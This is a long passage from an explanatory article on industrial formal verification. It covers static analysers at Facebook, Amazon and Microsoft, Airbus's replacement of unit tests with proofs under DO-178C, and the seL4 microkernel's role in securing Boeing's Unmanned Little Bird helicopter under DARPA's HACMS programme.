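| Zoncolan | During review or later | The author or a security engineer | Sometimes | About 80% acted on |
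| SDV, Windows 7 | Late in development | The driver's developers | Yes | All bugs fixed |
| Zelkova, S3 setting | When a customer submits a policy | The customer | Yes | The policy never takes effect |

In every successful case, the result reached someone who was responsible for the code or policy and could change it. Early reporting helped Infer but was not always necessary. SDV ran after all the other tools, and Microsoft still fixed everything it found, presumably because a driver could not ship otherwise.

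False alarms matter more when a check can block a release, because a mistaken result then delays correct work, whereas a developer can dismiss a mistaken comment in code review. Infer's comments were useful even though up to a fifth of them may have been wrong, while Microsoft made SDV compulsory only when its false-alarm rate was under 4%. Facebook applied the same principle to Zoncolan and enabled only about a third of its categories of finding during code review. A blocking check also has to be fast enough for the point at which it runs. ShardStore's checks can take a while because they run before a deployment, but a customer who saves an S3 policy expects an answer within seconds.

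### Must an analyser find every bug?

RacerD is not sound. Its developers proved that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version reports only real races, although it may miss some. *RacerD* lists what the tool's users valued: quick reports, the ability to handle very large programs, little preparation and findings worth reading. The News Feed engineers could not have waited another year for a proof tool. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Peter O'Hearn, one of the researchers behind Infer, generalises the argument by contrasting "pay as you go" verification with methods that require engineers to write many specifications and complete whole proofs before they get any benefit.

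In the year to March 2018, Facebook also knew of very few Android data races that RacerD had missed, and it missed those because of three errors in its own code. But this record includes only races that somebody noticed, and data races are notoriously hard to reproduce. The company's analysts admit that the bugs an analyser misses are hard to count.

Engineers usually need soundness because they want to rely on a clean result. Airbus could not use an unsound tool in place of Astrée to establish that a program has no run-time errors. The same applies in security, because an attacker needs only one exposed storage bucket. Backes and colleagues reject pattern searches for this reason, even though such searches sometimes help.

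Tools that aim at soundness can also miss bugs. While building the second version of SLAM, Ball and colleagues found that the first had sometimes "verified" drivers it should not have, because the simplified programs it checked left out some possible behaviour. Even without this flaw, SLAM's results would have depended on a hand-written model of Windows and on the assumption that drivers do only one thing at a time.

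How hard it is to make an analyser sound depends largely on the language it analyses. Amazon's policies have no loops and do not manage memory, so Zelkova can consider every request and still answer 99% of questions within 160 milliseconds. When it cannot decide in time, it returns "unknown". For large concurrent Java programs, Facebook's analysts had to choose between a proof and a tool that engineers could use immediately.

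Microsoft made a similar choice when it replaced SDV with CodeQL. SDV was designed to examine every path through a driver, while a CodeQL query finds only the patterns its author described. Microsoft gave up the stronger guarantee for a tool it could maintain and apply to more drivers. It has not published a comparison of the bugs the two tools catch, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change made drivers more reliable.

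## Why did Airbus replace some unit tests with proofs?

Airbus wanted proofs so that it could stop running some tests, whereas Microsoft and Facebook ran their analysers in addition to ordinary tests. In the late 1990s, engineers at Aérospatiale Matra Airbus, the French part of the company, tried a proof tool called Caveat. In *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software*, Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues (1999) wanted such a tool to work "in replacement (not in addition)" of the most tedious and expensive tests.

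Airbus replaced some unit tests with proofs mainly because of cost. The safety record suggests that testing worked. In *Testing or Formal Verification*, Moy and Ledinot (2013) wrote that they knew of no deaths caused by software failing to implement its requirements since 1992, when the aviation standard then in use came out.

### What certification requires

Aviation authorities judge an airliner's software against a standard called DO-178, or ED-12 in Europe. It has five assurance levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. At Airbus, software for flight controls and cockpit warnings is typically level A, B or C, and maintenance software is typically D or E.

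Engineers first write high-level requirements, which state what the software as a whole must do (for example, never command more than 100% engine power). They then derive low-level requirements from these, with enough detail to code from. At Airbus, each low-level requirement describes a single function of the program, such as one that adds a correction to the current command and caps the result at 100.

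Engineers must review each of these documents against the one it came from, and test the finished program against both sets of requirements. Airbus traditionally wrote its low-level requirements in informal pseudo-code. Testers had to interpret the pseudo-code, choose inputs and work out the expected outputs by hand. Colleagues then reviewed the tests, and the testers ran them on the same kind of processor the aircraft uses.

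Testers also measure structural coverage, or how much of the program's code the tests exercise. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also produce both outcomes of every decision. At level A, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the decision "on the ground and slower than 80 knots", this takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. A decision with ten conditions needs at least eleven tests.

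*Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (Wiels, Delmas and colleagues, 2012) put verification at more than half the cost of developing critical software. By 2018 the share at Airbus had reached about 70%, according to *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues). The programs were also growing, and the A380's avionics contain more than 100 million lines of code.

### Proving a five-line function

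The French atomic energy commission (CEA) developed Caveat, a tool that analyses C programs. Airbus calls its use of the tool "unit proof" because it replaces unit tests. Duprat and colleagues report that only the design phase and the checking of individual functions changed in the A380's development process.

In unit proof, an engineer rewrites each low-level requirement as a precondition, which states what the function may assume about its inputs, and a postcondition, which states what must be true when it finishes. The capped addition could look like this in C:

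```
int add_capped(int a, int b) {
    int s = a + b;
    if (s > 100) s = 100;
    return s;
}
```

The precondition is that a and b both lie between 0 and 100. The postcondition is

result = min(a + b, 100).

The tool works backwards from the postcondition. At each line it computes the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition that must hold before the line so that the required condition holds after it. For an assignment, it replaces the variable with the value it receives. For an "if", it requires the right outcome in both cases:

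| Point in the program | Condition that must hold there |
|---|---|
| Before "return s" | s = min(a + b, 100) |
| Before the "if" | (s > 100 ⇒ 100 = min(a + b, 100)) ∧ (s ≤ 100 ⇒ s = min(a + b, 100)) |
| Before "int s = a + b" | (a + b > 100 ⇒ 100 = min(a + b, 100)) ∧ (a + b ≤ 100 ⇒ a + b = min(a + b, 100)) |

The last condition involves only the inputs, and both halves follow from the definition of a minimum. A theorem prover can confirm this automatically, so the function is correct for all 10,201 pairs of inputs that the precondition allows.

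Suppose the programmer had typed 101 instead of 100 in the comparison. Tests with sums of 50, 100 and 150 would still pass and would satisfy even the coverage rule for level A. The proof would fail, because for inputs such as 50 and 51 the last condition would require 101 = min(101, 100).

Loops are harder, since the engineer may have to supply an invariant, but loops in avionics code are usually simple. If the function calls another, the engineers replace the called function with a stand-in. Souyris and colleagues point out that unit proof therefore cannot reveal when the caller is based on a wrong assumption about what the other function does. Integration tests, which run the functions together, still have to catch such errors.

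The trials in the 1990s had already shown where proof could save work. One module computed ten yes/no outputs from 32 yes/no inputs, which have about 4.3 billion combinations, and Caveat proved that at least one output is always on. Another function decided whether the aircraft's computer should accept a file from a floppy disk. Proving its 20 properties took about 20% less time than testing them. Randimbivololona and colleagues expected similar savings on much of their software, because a lot of avionics code consists of such checks. They also found that an ordinary software engineer could start proving properties after a week's training.

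### What replaces structural coverage

DO-178B, the 1992 version of the standard, was written around tests, so Airbus had to persuade the authorities to accept unit proof as an alternative. A proof does not run the program, so there is no coverage to measure. Airbus argued that the properties it had proved described everything each function does, and supported this with further proofs and reviews. It also had to qualify Caveat by running the tool on a representative set of cases and showing that it gave the expected results.

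The rules changed in December 2011 with DO-178C and its formal methods supplement, DO-333, which explicitly allow proof to replace some tests. DO-333 shows that the authorities accepted the method. But an Airbus engineer and researchers from the aerospace laboratory Onera helped write the new rules, so DO-333 is not independent evidence of how well the method works.

In place of structural coverage, DO-333 requires four activities. Moy and Ledinot describe how unit proof at Airbus satisfies each:

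| Activity | What engineers must show | What Airbus does |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | Every requirement has been verified, and every assumption behind the proofs is justified | Proves every property and verifies the assumptions |
| Complete | The requirements specify an output for every input, and the inputs that lead to every output | Has the tool check that no input is left out, and reviews the outputs by hand |
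| Dataflow | No output depends on data that it should not depend on | Compares the data that the code uses with the design |
| Extraneous | No code lacks a requirement | Looks for unreachable code in a separate manual review |

The requirement for the capped addition is complete because it specifies a result for every sum, whether at most 100 or more than 100. But no tool can check whether the cap should have been 95. Moy and Ledinot note that errors in software already in service tend to come from the requirements rather than the code.

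Engineers have to search for extraneous code manually because DO-178C doesn't allow unsound tools for the task, and any tool practical enough to use would miss some of this code.

Proofs also cannot replace every test, since DO-178 will always require engineers to run the software on the real hardware. A new aircraft often has newly designed computers, and large test campaigns help Airbus find their faults early. Souyris and colleagues therefore saw a drawback in cutting tests too far, even where a proof could replace them.

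### Ruling out run-time errors

The proof of the capped addition treats a + b as ordinary arithmetic, but in C a sum too large for its type overflows, which is undefined behaviour. Caveat assumes that no such run-time errors occur (Correnson and Souyris, 2017, *From 80% to 99%*). Airbus uses the analyser Astrée to check that assumption for the whole program.

Astrée computes a range for each variable at each point in the program, wide enough to include every value the variable can have. If a and b lie between 0 and 100, their sum lies between 0 and 200, far below the limit of about 2.1 billion for a 32-bit integer. After the "if", s lies between 0 and 100 again.

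A flight-control program repeats the same calculations every few milliseconds, so a variable that grows a little each time might seem to grow forever. Astrée therefore uses the maximum length of a flight to limit how large the variable can get. For example, a counter that goes up by one every 10 milliseconds reaches only 3.6 million in ten hours.

An analyser that tracks only the range of each variable loses the connections between variables. If x lies between 0 and 10 and y = x + 1, then y − x is always 1. But from the two ranges alone, the analyser calculates that y − x lies between −9 and 11, so it warns of a possible division by zero if the program divides by y − x. To prevent such false alarms, Astrée's developers added specialised methods for calculations common in flight-control software, including digital filters.

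In a 2007 study, Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, ran the tool on a control program with about 200,000 lines of C and more than 10,000 global variables. Each run took about six hours. The number of alarms fell as follows:

| Stage | Alarms |
|---|---|
| First run | 467 |
| After adjusting general settings | 327 |
| After a hint about one widely used function | 11 |
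| At the end | No false alarms |

The function in the third row estimates values between the entries of a table and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. In the case the engineers examined, neighbouring entries always differed by more than 1, but Astrée had not retained the information that they were neighbours. The hint made it analyse each position in the table separately, which also removed alarms in other code that used the function's results.

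At least one of the last 11 alarms was genuine. A constant was too large for its type, and the C standard leaves the result to the compiler. Most compilers would have handled it as the programmer intended, so the fault was not dangerous. A small change to the constant removed the alarm.

Airbus's engineers insisted on eliminating every false alarm because a person has to trace each one back through the program, which is slow and error-prone. A real alarm can also hide others, because after Astrée warns about a possible error, it analyses the rest of the program as though the error had not occurred. For example, if two lines in a row divide by the same variable, it warns only about the first.

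Unlike Caveat, which replaced some unit tests, Astrée mainly strengthened the unit proofs by checking for run-time errors that could have invalidated them. Brahmi and colleagues describe it as automating code reviews, and Moy and Ledinot say that Airbus did not see it as an alternative to testing.

### One requirement for both proof and test

By 2010 Caveat was becoming obsolete, and Airbus wanted to replace it with Frama-C, a newer set of tools from the CEA. Caveat completed 96% of its proofs automatically, and Airbus asked for at least the same rate from Frama-C. In 2011 Frama-C completed less than 50% automatically on some of Airbus's code. By 2016 the rate was between 90% and 100% in each of the 15 program modules for which Correnson and Souyris give results. Airbus began deploying Frama-C in 2017.

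Brahmi and colleagues write that even with better provers, the effect of formal methods on efficiency had so far been limited, because engineers still had to prepare the tools' inputs by hand. Airbus therefore redesigned its whole process around formal low-level requirements. An engineer writes each requirement once, in a language called DCSL, and a compiler turns it into either a contract for the proof tool or a program that checks the results of tests. A configuration file ensures that every function is either proved or tested.

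For example, one function reports whether a piece of hardware has finished transferring data. It must read the hardware's status exactly once and return "busy" if the transfer is still running, "error" if it ended with an error, and "OK" otherwise. Previously, only integration tests could check how often a function read the hardware. Frama-C automatically proved that the function meets the whole requirement.

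If a proof turns out to be impractical, for instance because the code uses a linked list, engineers can test the function without rewriting its requirement and only have to choose the inputs. The outcome of an attempted proof can therefore change what engineers do next for an individual function. They always test assembly code, because the proof tool accepts only C.

Airbus aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%, but in 2018 Brahmi and colleagues reported that they had not met this target. They had no definite measurements yet, but were very confident of a 50% gain in productivity on two medium-sized projects. They based this partly on the amount of automation. In the software for the data-transfer hardware, tools had generated 78% of the design, code and verification data.

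*Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2020) reported more results two years later. About 60 developers had used the process on three new products with 3,315 C functions, and had proved 98.5% of them. Only 10% of the functions needed a loop invariant, and 2.3% needed a person to help finish a proof. Counting the 230 assembly routines, the developers proved about 92% of the code units and tested the rest. The projects kept to their schedules, and the authority accepted their plans.

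These figures show that proof had become the normal method on these products. The 2020 results include no cost figure, so it is unclear whether Airbus ever reached savings of 75%, or even 50%. The best evidence that Airbus found the process worthwhile is that the company required it for all new avionics software developed in-house.

The developers also reported that some of them had split their programs into too many small functions, and that some had written the code before the requirement. Writing the code first is risky because the requirement may then describe what the code does rather than what it should do, and a proof would not reveal the difference. Each developer needed 12 days of training, more than the week that had been enough for Caveat, though the new course covered the whole process.

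### Dassault's gain came from repetition

Dassault Aviation, which makes Falcon business jets, had manual checks to replace rather than unit tests. Since 2004 it had been experimenting with proofs that its flight-control software keeps working when it receives abnormal inputs. Its engineers had been checking by hand that no input could violate the program's internal conditions, because testing would have been costly and inconclusive.

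Each program had about 50,000 lines, and the engineers had to prove a few hundred conditions, most of which required a value to stay within a range. A Frama-C analysis that computes ranges, much as Astrée does, proved about 85% of the conditions. Weakest-precondition proofs, like those in Airbus's unit proof, covered the rest.

An expert took about one month to set up the analysis. The manual check also took about one month, but the engineers had to repeat it for every release. Proof therefore saved about a month on each release after the first, until somebody changed the program's algorithms substantially.

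Airbus also found that unit proof saved effort mainly because it made maintenance easier. A proof that takes as long as a test the first time can still be worthwhile if engineers can rerun it after each change. Dassault's estimate is more concrete than anything Airbus has published about its savings, but it comes from an experiment. Moy and Ledinot's article also has authors from both aircraft makers and from AdaCore, which sells proof tools.

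### A proved compiler

A proof about the C code doesn't check the compiler's output, as a unit test on the real processor does. Airbus's engineers therefore had to analyse the compiled code to show that the compiler had preserved the properties they proved. At level A, DO-178 usually requires them to trace the compiled code back to the source as well.

Optimisation makes this harder. A compiler might translate the "if" in the capped addition into a single instruction that picks the smaller of two numbers, so the compiled function has no branch matching the one in the source. Engineers can choose compiler settings that keep the structure of the compiled code close to that of the source, but the program may then run more slowly.

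CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program specifies, even after optimisation. Its developers proved this once for the compiler, and the proof covers every program it compiles. In the process that Airbus described in 2018, using CompCert therefore removes the need for the analysis that traces compiled code back to the source. The proof still depends on accurate mathematical descriptions of C and the processor.

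It took Airbus a long time to obtain this benefit. Its engineers were already considering a verified compiler in 2009 and were still introducing CompCert into real projects in 2018. Leroy and Blazy (2018) describe how another company used CompCert to gain certification credit, meaning that the authorities accepted its use as evidence, but this was under IEC 60880, a standard for nuclear power plants.

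Aviation followed in early 2026, when CompCert was qualified for a new multi-function computer on the ATR 42 and 72 regional turboprops. Brahmi and colleagues had named this computer in 2018 as one of the next projects for Airbus's new process. According to the CompCert project, this was the first time using a compiler had earned credit for critical avionics software under DO-178C and DO-333. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, did the work with guidance from Airbus. Its announcement, Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*, explains that proofs about source code can now replace some tests of the compiled program, but does not give the number.

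Other manufacturers seem to have been slow to use the new rules. Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, observed that no certification project had yet acknowledged using DO-333, five years after its adoption. He blamed the lack of agreement on how to apply it. Moy manages the proof tool SPARK at AdaCore and had an interest in wider use, so he had little reason to understate how many projects used the standard. The standard has not been replaced since, and EUROCAE, which publishes the European version, was still teaching it in October 2026 in its training course *ED-12C Aviation Software Standards*.

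## How did a proof about a small kernel reshape a helicopter's software?

The Unmanned Little Bird is a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. One of its two computers ran 87,000 lines of C++ on top of Linux, so proving the software one function at a time, as Airbus's developers do, would have been impractical. Boeing's engineers instead rearranged the software around seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of C that researchers in Australia had already proved correct. Much of the other code stayed unproved.

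### What a program can touch

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. In mainstream systems it includes device drivers, file systems and network code, and an error in any of these can expose the whole machine. A microkernel leaves these components out and runs them as ordinary programs, which it keeps apart from one another. According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), a conventional kernel is typically about a thousand times the size of a microkernel. The seL4 microkernel does little more than run threads, map memory, pass messages, share out processor time and forward signals from the hardware.

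A program can use an object the kernel manages only if it holds a capability, which combines a reference to the object with a set of rights over it. The kernel stores the capabilities itself, so programs can't forge them. For example, a camera program may hold a capability to send messages to a mailbox from which a navigation program receives. The camera program still can't read the navigation program's memory or stop it from running, because it has no capability for either.

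### What the researchers proved

The central proof, finished in July 2009, establishes functional correctness, which here means that the C code refines an abstract specification of the kernel. For every user program u,

behaviours(C code, u) ⊆ behaviours(specification, u).

The specification leaves out most of the detail. For scheduling, it allows the kernel to switch to any thread that is ready to run, or to an idle thread. Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the C code making this choice takes hundreds of lines. The theorem also rules out buffer overflows, use-after-free errors and crashes in the proved code.

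A kernel could meet its specification and still let one program overwrite another, if the specification allowed it. The researchers therefore proved three security properties as well. Each concerns an access policy, which lists the rights that every component has over the others:

- **Authority confinement:** If the capabilities grant no more than the policy at the start, they never will. No component can gain a right that the policy does not give it.
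- **Integrity:** A component cannot change any data that the policy does not allow it to change, even by calling the kernel. The camera program can affect only itself and the navigation program's message buffer and waiting state.
- **Confidentiality:** A component cannot learn anything about another unless the policy lets information flow between them. This requires a more restricted configuration than integrity does.

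Authority confinement lets engineers reason about a short, fixed policy instead of the many capabilities that programs create and pass around while the system runs. Integrity carries over from the specification to the C code through refinement.

On some processors, the guarantee also extends to the machine code. The seL4 team uses an ordinary compiler rather than a verified one like CompCert, and a separate tool proves that the compiler's output matches the C code.

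### What the proofs leave out

The proofs assume that the hardware works as described, that the small amount of hand-written assembly code is correct, and that the kernel starts up properly. An attacker who can flip bits in memory chips by reading them very rapidly, for instance, violates the first assumption.

Another gap is that many devices can write to memory without going through the kernel. A hardware unit can restrict them, but none of the proved configurations takes it into account, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*.

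The confidentiality proof also doesn't cover leaks through timing. If two programs share a processor cache, one program's memory use can push the other's data out of it. The second program's reads then become slower, and measuring the delay can reveal something about what the first was doing. Researchers were still working towards a proof against such leaks in June 2026, as *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes.

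The proofs cover only a single processor core, and their extent depends on the kind of processor:

| Version of seL4 | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code checked | Can host virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 32-bit Arm with virtualisation | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
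| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No | No |

Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the original verification, finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm only in 2026. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that Proofcraft also proved functional correctness on RISC-V that year, for a version of the kernel that can guarantee each program a share of processor time.

Nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in seL4's proved code since 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, but people have found small defects in every kind of unproved code in the kernel. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes one, present from version 4.0.0 to 13.0.0, that let a program crash the x86 version of the kernel when the kernel was hosting virtual machines. Anthropic later reported several more problems outside the proofs, and version 17.0.0 fixed them.

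### Twenty person-years

Designing and writing seL4 took two person-years, and all the proofs took 18. The proof of functional correctness took 11 of those 18 and was 200,000 lines long. The proofs have since grown to over a million lines.

Klein and colleagues compare the total of 20 person-years with the six that another team spent on a microkernel of similar size without proofs. They also estimate that certifying this much code by traditional methods at the highest level of the Common Criteria, a security standard, would take more than 45.9 person-years. The first comparison uses recorded effort, while the second relies on a cost model and comes from people with an interest in the result.

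The need for proofs was a strong reason to keep the kernel small. Heiser writes that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, n. Splitting a kernel into k equal and independent modules would cut the work from n² to k(n/k)² = n²/k. But a microkernel's functions depend heavily on one another, so splitting it up helps little, and the surest way to save work was to leave functions out.

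The seL4 kernel leaves out memory management. After starting up, it hands all free memory to the first user program. A program that wants a new thread must give the kernel some of its own memory to hold the thread's records. The kernel therefore cannot run out of memory, and no program can use up another's memory. The drawback is that somebody else has to write the memory manager, as well as the drivers and the file system.

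### An hour to take over a helicopter

In 2012 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out whether formal methods could keep attackers out of vehicles. The aircraft team included Rockwell Collins, Boeing, seL4's developers, the software company Galois and the University of Minnesota. It had $18 million for four and a half years, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*.

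The researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter whose software was open to everyone on the programme. Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the Little Bird. A "Red Team" of professional penetration testers attacked the vehicles at the start and after each of three 18-month phases. In *The HACMS program*, the programme's managers, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), explain that the attackers knew the full design and source code but at first could attack only remotely.

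In the first test, in early 2013, the Red Team broke into the Little Bird within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory errors in third-party components, according to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. The team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

The Little Bird has a flight computer, which keeps it in the air, and a mission computer, which talks to the ground station and handles the camera. The mission computer ran one large Linux application. An attacker who got into any part of it could reach the rest, and from there the flight computer.

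### The retrofit in four steps

Boeing's engineers did most of the work of moving the mission computer's software to seL4. Klein and colleagues describe a simplified version of the process:

1. The engineers put the whole application, with Linux, into one virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, but it made the next step possible.
2. They split the application into two virtual machines, one for communication with the ground station and one for the camera. A separate component gave both access to the network. The channels between the parts had to be narrow, since anything that a channel allows is also open to an attacker.
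3. They replaced the virtual machine for the ground station with smaller programs that run directly on seL4 and handle communication, encryption and the mission plan. The camera's software stayed on Linux.
4. They assessed the whole system, using what they knew about each part and about the connections between them.

Engineers could have divided the software into fewer or more parts. Using more parts provides more isolation, but it takes more work and requires more messages between the parts.

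In the second step, the engineers turned a diagram of boxes and arrows into capabilities. A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and a single error could open a path between two boxes. A tool called CAmkES generates the capabilities and the message-passing code from a description of the components and their connections. It also generates a proof that the capabilities connect two components only where the description does. An engineer can then check automatically whether, for example, the camera has the right to reset the mission manager.

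The engineers wrote the new programs in the third step in Ivory, a language that Galois developed for the project. Ivory compiles to C but prevents many of C's usual errors. For example, arrays have a fixed length, pointers cannot be null, and programs cannot do arithmetic on pointers. Like Rust, Ivory guarantees memory safety but not correct behaviour.

Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota supplied tools for checking the architecture. One of them, AGREE, uses a contract for each component that states what the component assumes and guarantees. It tries to prove that these contracts together imply a contract for the whole system. The engineers used AGREE to check that the helicopter follows a ground station's commands only if the station has the necessary level of authority.

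### Attacks in flight

In February 2017, the Little Bird took off from a Boeing site in Arizona and flew its course autonomously while software on board attacked it.

In one attack, a virus came from a compromised device in the USB socket that the helicopter uses for recording flight data. In the original software, the virus could spread from the data logger to the camera and fold the camera away. The camera can guide the aircraft, so the mission had to be abandoned (McKenna, 2017, *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*). In the new software, the logger and the camera each had their own partition and copy of Linux, and the virus could not leave the logger's partition.

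In the other attack, rogue camera software tried to divert the helicopter into airspace that was off limits for the test. The Red Team had root access to the camera's virtual machine, which gave it full control of everything inside, but the team still could not affect the flight.

The test is evidence that a decision had changed, because in 2013 it would not have been sensible to let the Red Team attack the helicopter with people on board. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* describes the agency as confident enough to risk the lives of two test pilots. That probably overstates the danger. The Red Team had already failed in the same test on the ground, and the safety pilot could override the autonomous controls, though he did not need to.

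### Why isolation was enough

Most of the code on the Little Bird had no proof of correctness, and no theorem covered the whole aircraft. The engineers had changed the architecture so that the most important security properties depended mainly on isolation.

The quadcopter is the clearest example. One of its requirements was that only authenticated commands from the ground station reach the flight computer. Its mission computer had these connections:

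- radio ↔ encryption component
- camera and Wi-Fi (in a Linux virtual machine) ↔ encryption component
- encryption component ↔ driver for the link to the flight computer

In the diagram, every path from the radio, the camera or the Wi-Fi to the flight computer passes through the encryption component. If the kernel enforces the diagram and the component forwards only authenticated commands, the requirement holds whatever the camera's software does. The diagram also shows that the encryption keys are safe from the camera, because the channel between the camera and the encryption component carries messages and gives no access to memory.

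The engineers thus had to trust the kernel, its configuration and one small component, but not Linux. On the Little Bird, the strength of the evidence varied from part to part:

| Part | Evidence | Worst result of an attack on it |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Proofs about the kernel | No part is isolated any more |
| Communication, encryption and mission manager | Memory safety from Ivory | False commands reach the flight computer |
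| Network component | Careful programming in C | Altered or lost packets, which are encrypted |
| Camera software and Linux | None | False data reaches the mission manager |
| Flight computer | Some parts in Ivory, on an unproved operating system | Loss of the aircraft, but an attacker must first get past the mission computer |

The argument had gaps even where the team had proofs. The link between the theorems and the security of the whole system was informal. CAmkES could prove its message-passing code correct for only one kind of connection, and the proof about the program that hands out the initial capabilities covered only a model of it.

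The proofs' coverage also depended on the kernel version. In 2018, Klein and colleagues reported complete proofs only for the ordinary 32-bit Arm version, and only functional correctness for the version with virtualisation. Since the Little Bird ran Linux in virtual machines, the integrity and confidentiality theorems apparently did not cover its kernel. An equivalent system on 64-bit Arm could now rely on both theorems, at least for the C code.

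### How much credit does the proof deserve?

Two attacks on one helicopter cannot show that it is secure. The rest of the Red Team's work is better evidence, because the team had six weeks with the source code in each assessment and found no exploitable vulnerability in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. In its final report, the team called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack", a more modest claim than DARPA's. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to break into a drone running seL4, and Heiser reports that none succeeded. These accounts come almost entirely from people who built or paid for the technology.

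It is harder to tell which change let the helicopter survive the two attacks. Between 2013 and 2017 the engineers separated the camera from the ground link, added authentication, rewrote code in a safer language and installed a proved kernel. Nobody tested a helicopter with the same partitions on an unproved kernel, and such a helicopter might well have survived them too.

The proof matters because it applies even to attacks that nobody tried. Attackers have found critical vulnerabilities in commercial microkernels whose makers also promise isolation, and unproved versions of seL4 have had errors that could crash the kernel. With an unproved kernel, the Red Team's failure would have shown only that this team found no way through in the time it had. The proof gives reason to expect that a better team would also fail to break the isolation, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

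### Harmful commands and false data

Isolation does not prevent harm that arrives through a permitted channel. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who controls the ground station and orders a drone to open its parachute while climbing. The command is correctly formed and authenticated, so a system like the quadcopter's would pass it on. In another case, a drone can crash under certain settings when its pitch rate reaches 221 degrees per second, although its software accepts limits of up to 1,800.

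HACMS deliberately excluded harmful commands from authorised users. Cofer and colleagues assumed that such a user may give a military aircraft any command, including one that destroys it. They also excluded radio jamming, which no software on the aircraft can prevent. These choices are reasonable for a military customer, but they narrowed what "secure" meant in the tests.

Amorim and colleagues propose adding a monitor that checks every command against rules, such as a ban on opening the parachute during a climb. An attacker who takes over the drone's network software could send commands around the monitor, so the design uses seL4's isolation to ensure that every command passes through it. The monitor is still needed because isolation alone cannot express the parachute rule. So far they have built this design for simulated drones.

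False data is a similar problem. An attacker in the camera's virtual machine could send the mission manager a wrong position, and the kernel would deliver it. The mission manager checks its inputs and can reject impossible values, but a plausible wrong position could still mislead a helicopter that is using its camera for guidance. The in-flight attack on the route does not show how well the checks would work against a patient attacker.

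### Did the helicopter become slower?

Virtual machines and messages between partitions take processor time, which matters on an aircraft whose software must meet fixed deadlines. Cofer and colleagues report that flight tests showed no loss of real-time performance, and according to DARPA the pilots noticed no difference. Both accounts are credible, because a serious delay would have shown up in flight, but neither gives timings, so it's unclear how much spare capacity the new software used.

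For software that needs several processor cores, the restriction to one core in the proofs is a bigger obstacle.

### Adoption since 2017

DARPA has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and Congress directed the Department of Defense to study the tools. Commercial use came later. The Chinese carmaker NIO has shipped seL4 in electric cars since 2024, and a company called MEP built it into a system for communication between aircraft and the ground.

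Adoption of seL4 has been slow despite such a striking demonstration. Heiser blames the same minimalism that made the proofs possible, and calls seL4 "the assembly language of" operating systems. Most successful projects so far had close help from seL4's creators or hired several graduates of their university. Newer systems built on seL4 are meant to remove the need for such expert help. A second-year student wrote the network driver for one of them, LionsOS, in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same device.

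Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, is now using seL4 in PROVERS, a DARPA programme that aims to make formal methods usable by ordinary engineers. Collins's RapidEdge software lets several drones plan and fly a mission together. In *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, Cofer (2025) reported in September that the software had completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included the real type of processor. The software ran unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4.

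RapidEdge needs more than one core to run fast enough, but seL4's multicore support was still under development. So the engineers ran one part of the software on seL4 and simulated the other parts elsewhere.

This is the first of the four steps from the Little Bird. Cofer lists stronger security among its benefits, but Klein and colleagues say that moving a system into a virtual machine adds none by itself. Both can be partly right because seL4 now controls the software's only connection to the outside, but an attacker who gets in through that connection can still reach everything inside. The planned next steps would change this by adding a firewall, a behaviour monitor and a separate virtual machine for trying out new functions. Collins is also using the HAMR tool to build an experimental, more modular version of the infrastructure for its air-launched drones and plans to write the final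 version in Rust, according to Hatcliff (2025).

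## What have formal guarantees missed?

The bugs that people have found in seL4 since 2009 were outside its proofs. Other formally checked systems have failed in similar ways. The fault can lie in any of five places:

- the property, if engineers proved something weaker than what users need
- the environment, if the proof assumes something untrue about the network, the disk or the hardware
- an unmodelled component, which nobody described formally
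- the tool, if it reports success without having checked anything
- the formalism, if the failure concerns something that the mathematical description leaves out, such as memory use or speed

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs about their running code. Two, IronFleet and Verdi, keep several servers in agreement. The third, Chapar, is a key-value store designed to provide causal consistency, meaning that nobody sees an effect without its cause.

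The researchers read the code, the specifications and the documentation, and listed what each system assumed. They then tried to violate these assumptions with a program that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and returned false error messages. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, but found none there:

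| System | Protocol | Connecting code | Specification | Tools |
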